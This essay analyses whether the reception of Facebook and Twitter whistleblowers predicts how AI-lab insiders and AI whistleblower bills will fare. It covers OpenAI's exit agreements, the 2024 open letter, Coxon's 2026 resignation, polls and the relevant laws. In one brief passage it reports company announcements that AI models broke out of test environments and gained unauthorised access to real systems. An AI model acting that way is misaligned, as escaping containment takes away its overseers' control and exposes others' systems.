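Another explanation for the stalled bills is that the parties agreed on who was to blame but not on the remedy. This fits proposals to change Section 230, because the parties still disagree about which posts companies should remove. It fits KOSA less well, because 91 senators agreed on a remedy, or at least on the bill's text. Some of that agreement depended on leaving a regulator to define "reasonable", and Markey's change of tone about the FTC suggests that such agreement can weaken quickly when the other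 party controls the regulator.

Congress can pass technology laws when the remedy is narrow. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, by 409–2 in the House. The act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. Some civil liberties groups objected, but the law covers a fairly definite kind of image, and Meta and the White House both supported it. This case alone is not enough to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

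California's privacy law was much broader than KOSA, and companies disliked it, but legislators had to act before Mactaggart's measure went to the voters. They unveiled the final deal and passed it within about a week. Federal law has no ballot initiatives, so Johnson could let KOSA expire without risking a worse law passed by voters.

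## How far the pattern carries over to AI laboratory insiders

Some of the senators who questioned Haugen and Zatko are now trying to protect people who speak out about AI companies. The six sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025) are the Republicans Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Grassley chaired Wylie's hearing in 2018, and all six except Schatz took part in Zatko's.

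Lawyers and campaigners also connect the earlier cases with AI. Lawrence Lessig, one of Haugen's volunteer lawyers, represented a group of OpenAI insiders without charge in 2024. AIWI, which advises employees of AI companies who are thinking of speaking out, presents Haugen as a case study and offers its readers free legal help. Her case is quite relevant to these employees because she complained partly about how Facebook managed the AI systems that chose what people saw.

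But AIWI's profile makes her effect on legislation look larger than it was. It credits her disclosures with contributing to the EU's Digital Services Act, although the European Commission had proposed that law before she went public. An employee who expected similar results could be disappointed.

The groups that Senator Chuck Grassley's office lists as supporting the federal bill include The Signals Network and Psst.org, which help technology workers disclose wrongdoing, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act. Evidence that Haugen or Zatko personally advises AI insiders is harder to find.

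### OpenAI's insiders in 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That week Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause, and within about a week the company released former employees from it.

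On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The dangers they listed ranged from misinformation to human extinction. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because these cover illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* also cites their argument that employees are often the only people who can see what happens inside the companies. The signers asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise that companies would not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous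 debate was crucial.

In July, anonymous OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators. Haugen had also gone to the SEC, but their complaint fitted its rules more easily than hers. Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements, and Schatz led a separate letter from Democratic senators and one independent.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had already proposed AI legislation together, held a Senate hearing for insiders that September. William Saunders, who had signed the letter, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. Two years earlier, Zatko had made a very similar claim about Twitter's engineers to many of the same senators.

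OpenAI's insiders made two kinds of complaint in quick succession. A document proved their complaint about exit agreements, former colleagues stood to lose money, and the company gave way within days. Their warnings about future AI led to letters, a hearing and bills. This is some evidence that documents and identifiable victims matter, but removing a contract clause was also a much smaller concession for OpenAI than slowing its research would have been.

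### Coxon, Robinson and a disputed firing

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He does not appear to have released internal documents or accused either company of breaking a particular law.

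The posts drew far more attention than the earlier AI disclosures. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views in five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, which implies about 6 million for Leike. One reader can account for several views on X. Even so, Coxon reached a mass audience without a newspaper that held exclusive documents or an organised release like Haugen's.

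Coxon's colleagues gave him unusual support. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Hubinger personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he and Coxon agreed on more than they disagreed on, but then released a plan for the company to go on developing AI. No executive at Facebook or Twitter had said anything like this about Haugen or Zatko.

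Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This makes a financial motive less likely, but it isn't evidence for or against his forecast.

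David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Facebook's argument that Haugen was too junior to know would be hard to use against Robinson, because his job was to describe how safe the models were.

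A firing in January 2026 looks more like Zatko's case. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is true, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking either way.

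### What polls can and cannot say about AI insiders

No pollster appears to have published results on whether Americans believed Coxon or what they thought of him. In the closest survey, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent programs. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

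The firm released these results the day after Coxon resigned, so it had almost certainly finished most of its interviews before anyone had read his posts. The poll therefore can't show that he changed opinion, but it suggests that the public he addressed already supported drastic action, much as Haugen's audience already distrusted Facebook. If the sample contained about 450 voters from each party, the 9-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gap is probably real but modest.

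The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, cites a Marist poll on whistleblowers in general, in which 81% of likely voters backed stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud. Whistleblower Network News paid for the poll, which Marist conducted in September 2020. Marist also asked whether there "should be stronger legal protections from harm" for federal employees who report fraud in government programmes, according to the outlet's *Marist Survey Results*. One of the outlet's editors wrote in The Hill that support was strong across all demographic groups.

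Fraud is an easy case for a whistleblower because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong, and investigators can check the accounts for it. Someone could want to protect an accountant who reports false invoices but be much less sure about a researcher who predicts a disaster. A more useful survey would describe a real claim by an AI insider and ask separately whether people believe it, what they think of the insider and what they want done.

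### How the AI cases differ

The table compares the three earlier whistleblowers with the AI insiders of 2024 and 2026. Its last two columns give the effect each difference should have on the AI insiders' reception and how much evidence supports that expectation.

| Feature | Wylie, Haugen and Zatko | AI insiders | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of claims | Contracts, research, internal records | Mostly personal judgement, apart from OpenAI's exit agreements | Less belief | Weak |
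| Time of harm | Mostly past or present | Mostly future | Less belief, slower action | Weak |
| Victims | Facebook and Twitter users, especially teenagers | Potentially everyone | Less support than for protecting children | Some, from polls on social media |
| Party associations | Trump's campaign, Democratic advisers, Elon Musk | Few so far, though Bernie Sanders backed Coxon | Less division, at least at first | Some, from one poll and one experiment |
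| Route | Regulators, Congress and newspapers | Mainly social media and open letters | Weaker legal protection | Strong |
| Company response | Denial and personal criticism | Concessions and partial agreement | More belief, perhaps less anger | None |

Haugen's readers had her documents, but a reader of Coxon's posts has to trust his judgement, or that of the colleagues who agreed with him. Those colleagues know the technology, but they work in the same place and have read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a document from someone who disagreed. Coxon's audience shows that a disclosure can get attention without documents, but it is unknown whether people will believe one without them.

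Another weakness of forecasts is that nobody can check them the way the Information Commissioner checked Cambridge Analytica's servers, so people may judge them by what they already think of AI or of whoever is repeating the warning. But some of what AI insiders describe has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An insider with records showing that managers had ignored warnings about such incidents would resemble Zatko more than Coxon.

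The companies made those announcements themselves, which left a whistleblower much less to reveal. The announcements also made Coxon's warning easier to picture, because readers had recently seen an example of a model escaping human control.

There is better evidence that the choice of victim affects support. In Morning Consult's October 2021 poll, stronger protections for children on social media were much more popular than regulating social media companies in general. AI campaigners seem to have noticed this. When the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and other groups urged Congress not to override state AI laws, they listed "risks to children" first among the dangers that AI whistleblowers had exposed. Campaigners against Facebook had found the same theme effective, though it left out many other victims. Such an omission could matter more for AI, because measures that protect children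 from chatbots may do little about the dangers Coxon had in mind.

The parties have not yet taken clear sides on AI insiders, and bills on advanced AI still attract sponsors from both. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, for example, lists three House Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of a bill for federal oversight of the most powerful models. But Sanders, an independent on the left, embraced Coxon's warning within a day and promised legislation, while the Trump administration wants to win an AI race with China. That gives Republicans a reason to see a pause as left-wing and helpful to China. Opponents could use this to attack AI insiders as partisan. In Grow Progress's experiment on Haugen, an attack on her as a partisan activist probably reduced Trump voters' support for regulation, but nobody seems to have tested the same attack on an AI insider.

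The effect of Amodei's agreement is the hardest to predict. Facebook helped make Wylie credible in 2018 by confirming part of his story, and Amodei's reply should do the same for Coxon. It could also strengthen the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is marketing, and it leaves journalists without a factual dispute like the one that kept the Facebook story going. Paddo concluded that Coxon and Amodei had agreed on the facts all along. Their dispute was over whether a company that believes the danger is real should keep building, and leaked documents can't settle that question.

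### What the law protects in December 2026

An insider's choice of whom to tell has clearer consequences, because statutes list who may receive a protected disclosure. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of leading AI companies. The section covers workers who report lawbreaking to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law, the gap the signers of the 2024 letter had complained about.

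California partly closed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

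These terms are narrow. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed children one at a time would probably not qualify, even though child safety is the subject on which politicians most readily agree. The provision also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson probably had such a job, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, may not have. Posts on X are not among the law's reporting channels in any case.

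The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, covering current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI notes that the bill also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal an AI model. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, as under the Dodd-Frank Act. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* adds that they could take their case to federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided it within 180 days.

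Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several weaknesses. An employer could defend itself by showing that it had responded in some way to the danger, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. Researchers at outside organisations that test models often have no contract of their own with the AI company, so the bill might not protect them from that company. The bill also leaves out violations of state AI laws, although states have legislated faster than Congress.

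The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the public. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. Without that change, an AI employee who gave documents to a newspaper would be in much the same position as Haugen. Coxon's warning might also have been too general to count as reporting a "specific" danger, even if he had sent it to a regulator.

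Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says that restrictive agreements discourage people from contacting the government. The bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps people only after they have spoken. They prefer the SEC's rule, which lets the agency punish a company merely for imposing an agreement that could silence people. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in its 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty.

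Shares matter more to employees of AI companies than they did to Wylie, Haugen or Zatko. They can make up a large part of an employee's pay, and employees of a private company often need its permission to sell them. The bill does not mention shares, and Sayidali and colleagues think courts might disagree about whether taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation. They argue that adding one sentence to the bill could settle the question.

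Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the National Whistleblower Center describes it as stalled in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither appears to have become law by 5 December 2026. A Republican and a Democrat in the House together released a draft Great American AI Act that also includes whistleblower protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this draft would restrict some state AI laws for three years, so its supporters have to overcome the same dispute over state law that held up the privacy and child-safety bills.

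From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects some disclosures to the press, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does. But it requires a suspected breach of EU law, and an engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it against an American employer.

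### Whether these are the right precedents

The earlier cases seem most useful for predicting how institutions will behave. AI insiders depend on the same Senate committees, and often on the same lawyers and securities rules, as the platform whistleblowers did. Their bill has sponsors from both parties but has not had a floor vote, as was true of the Kids Online Safety Act for two years. Companies still have the advantage in any dispute over why they fired someone. An AI insider with documents about present harm, especially to children, could reasonably expect a reception like Haugen's.

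Coxon's case is a much poorer match. Wylie, Haugen and Zatko revealed things their companies had kept from the public, which investigators could later check, whereas Coxon told people what he expected to happen, and his chief executive largely agreed. Meta's $17 billion settlement came nearly five years after Haugen testified, but only three months have passed since Coxon resigned, so the lack of laws or penalties so far is weak evidence about his eventual effect.

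Three American engineers may be a closer precedent for him than anyone at Facebook. In February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division because they thought nuclear power was too dangerous. They were warning mainly about accidents that had not yet happened. They received national attention, testified to Congress and campaigned for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear plants. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one that June. Public opposition to new plants rose sharply only in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.
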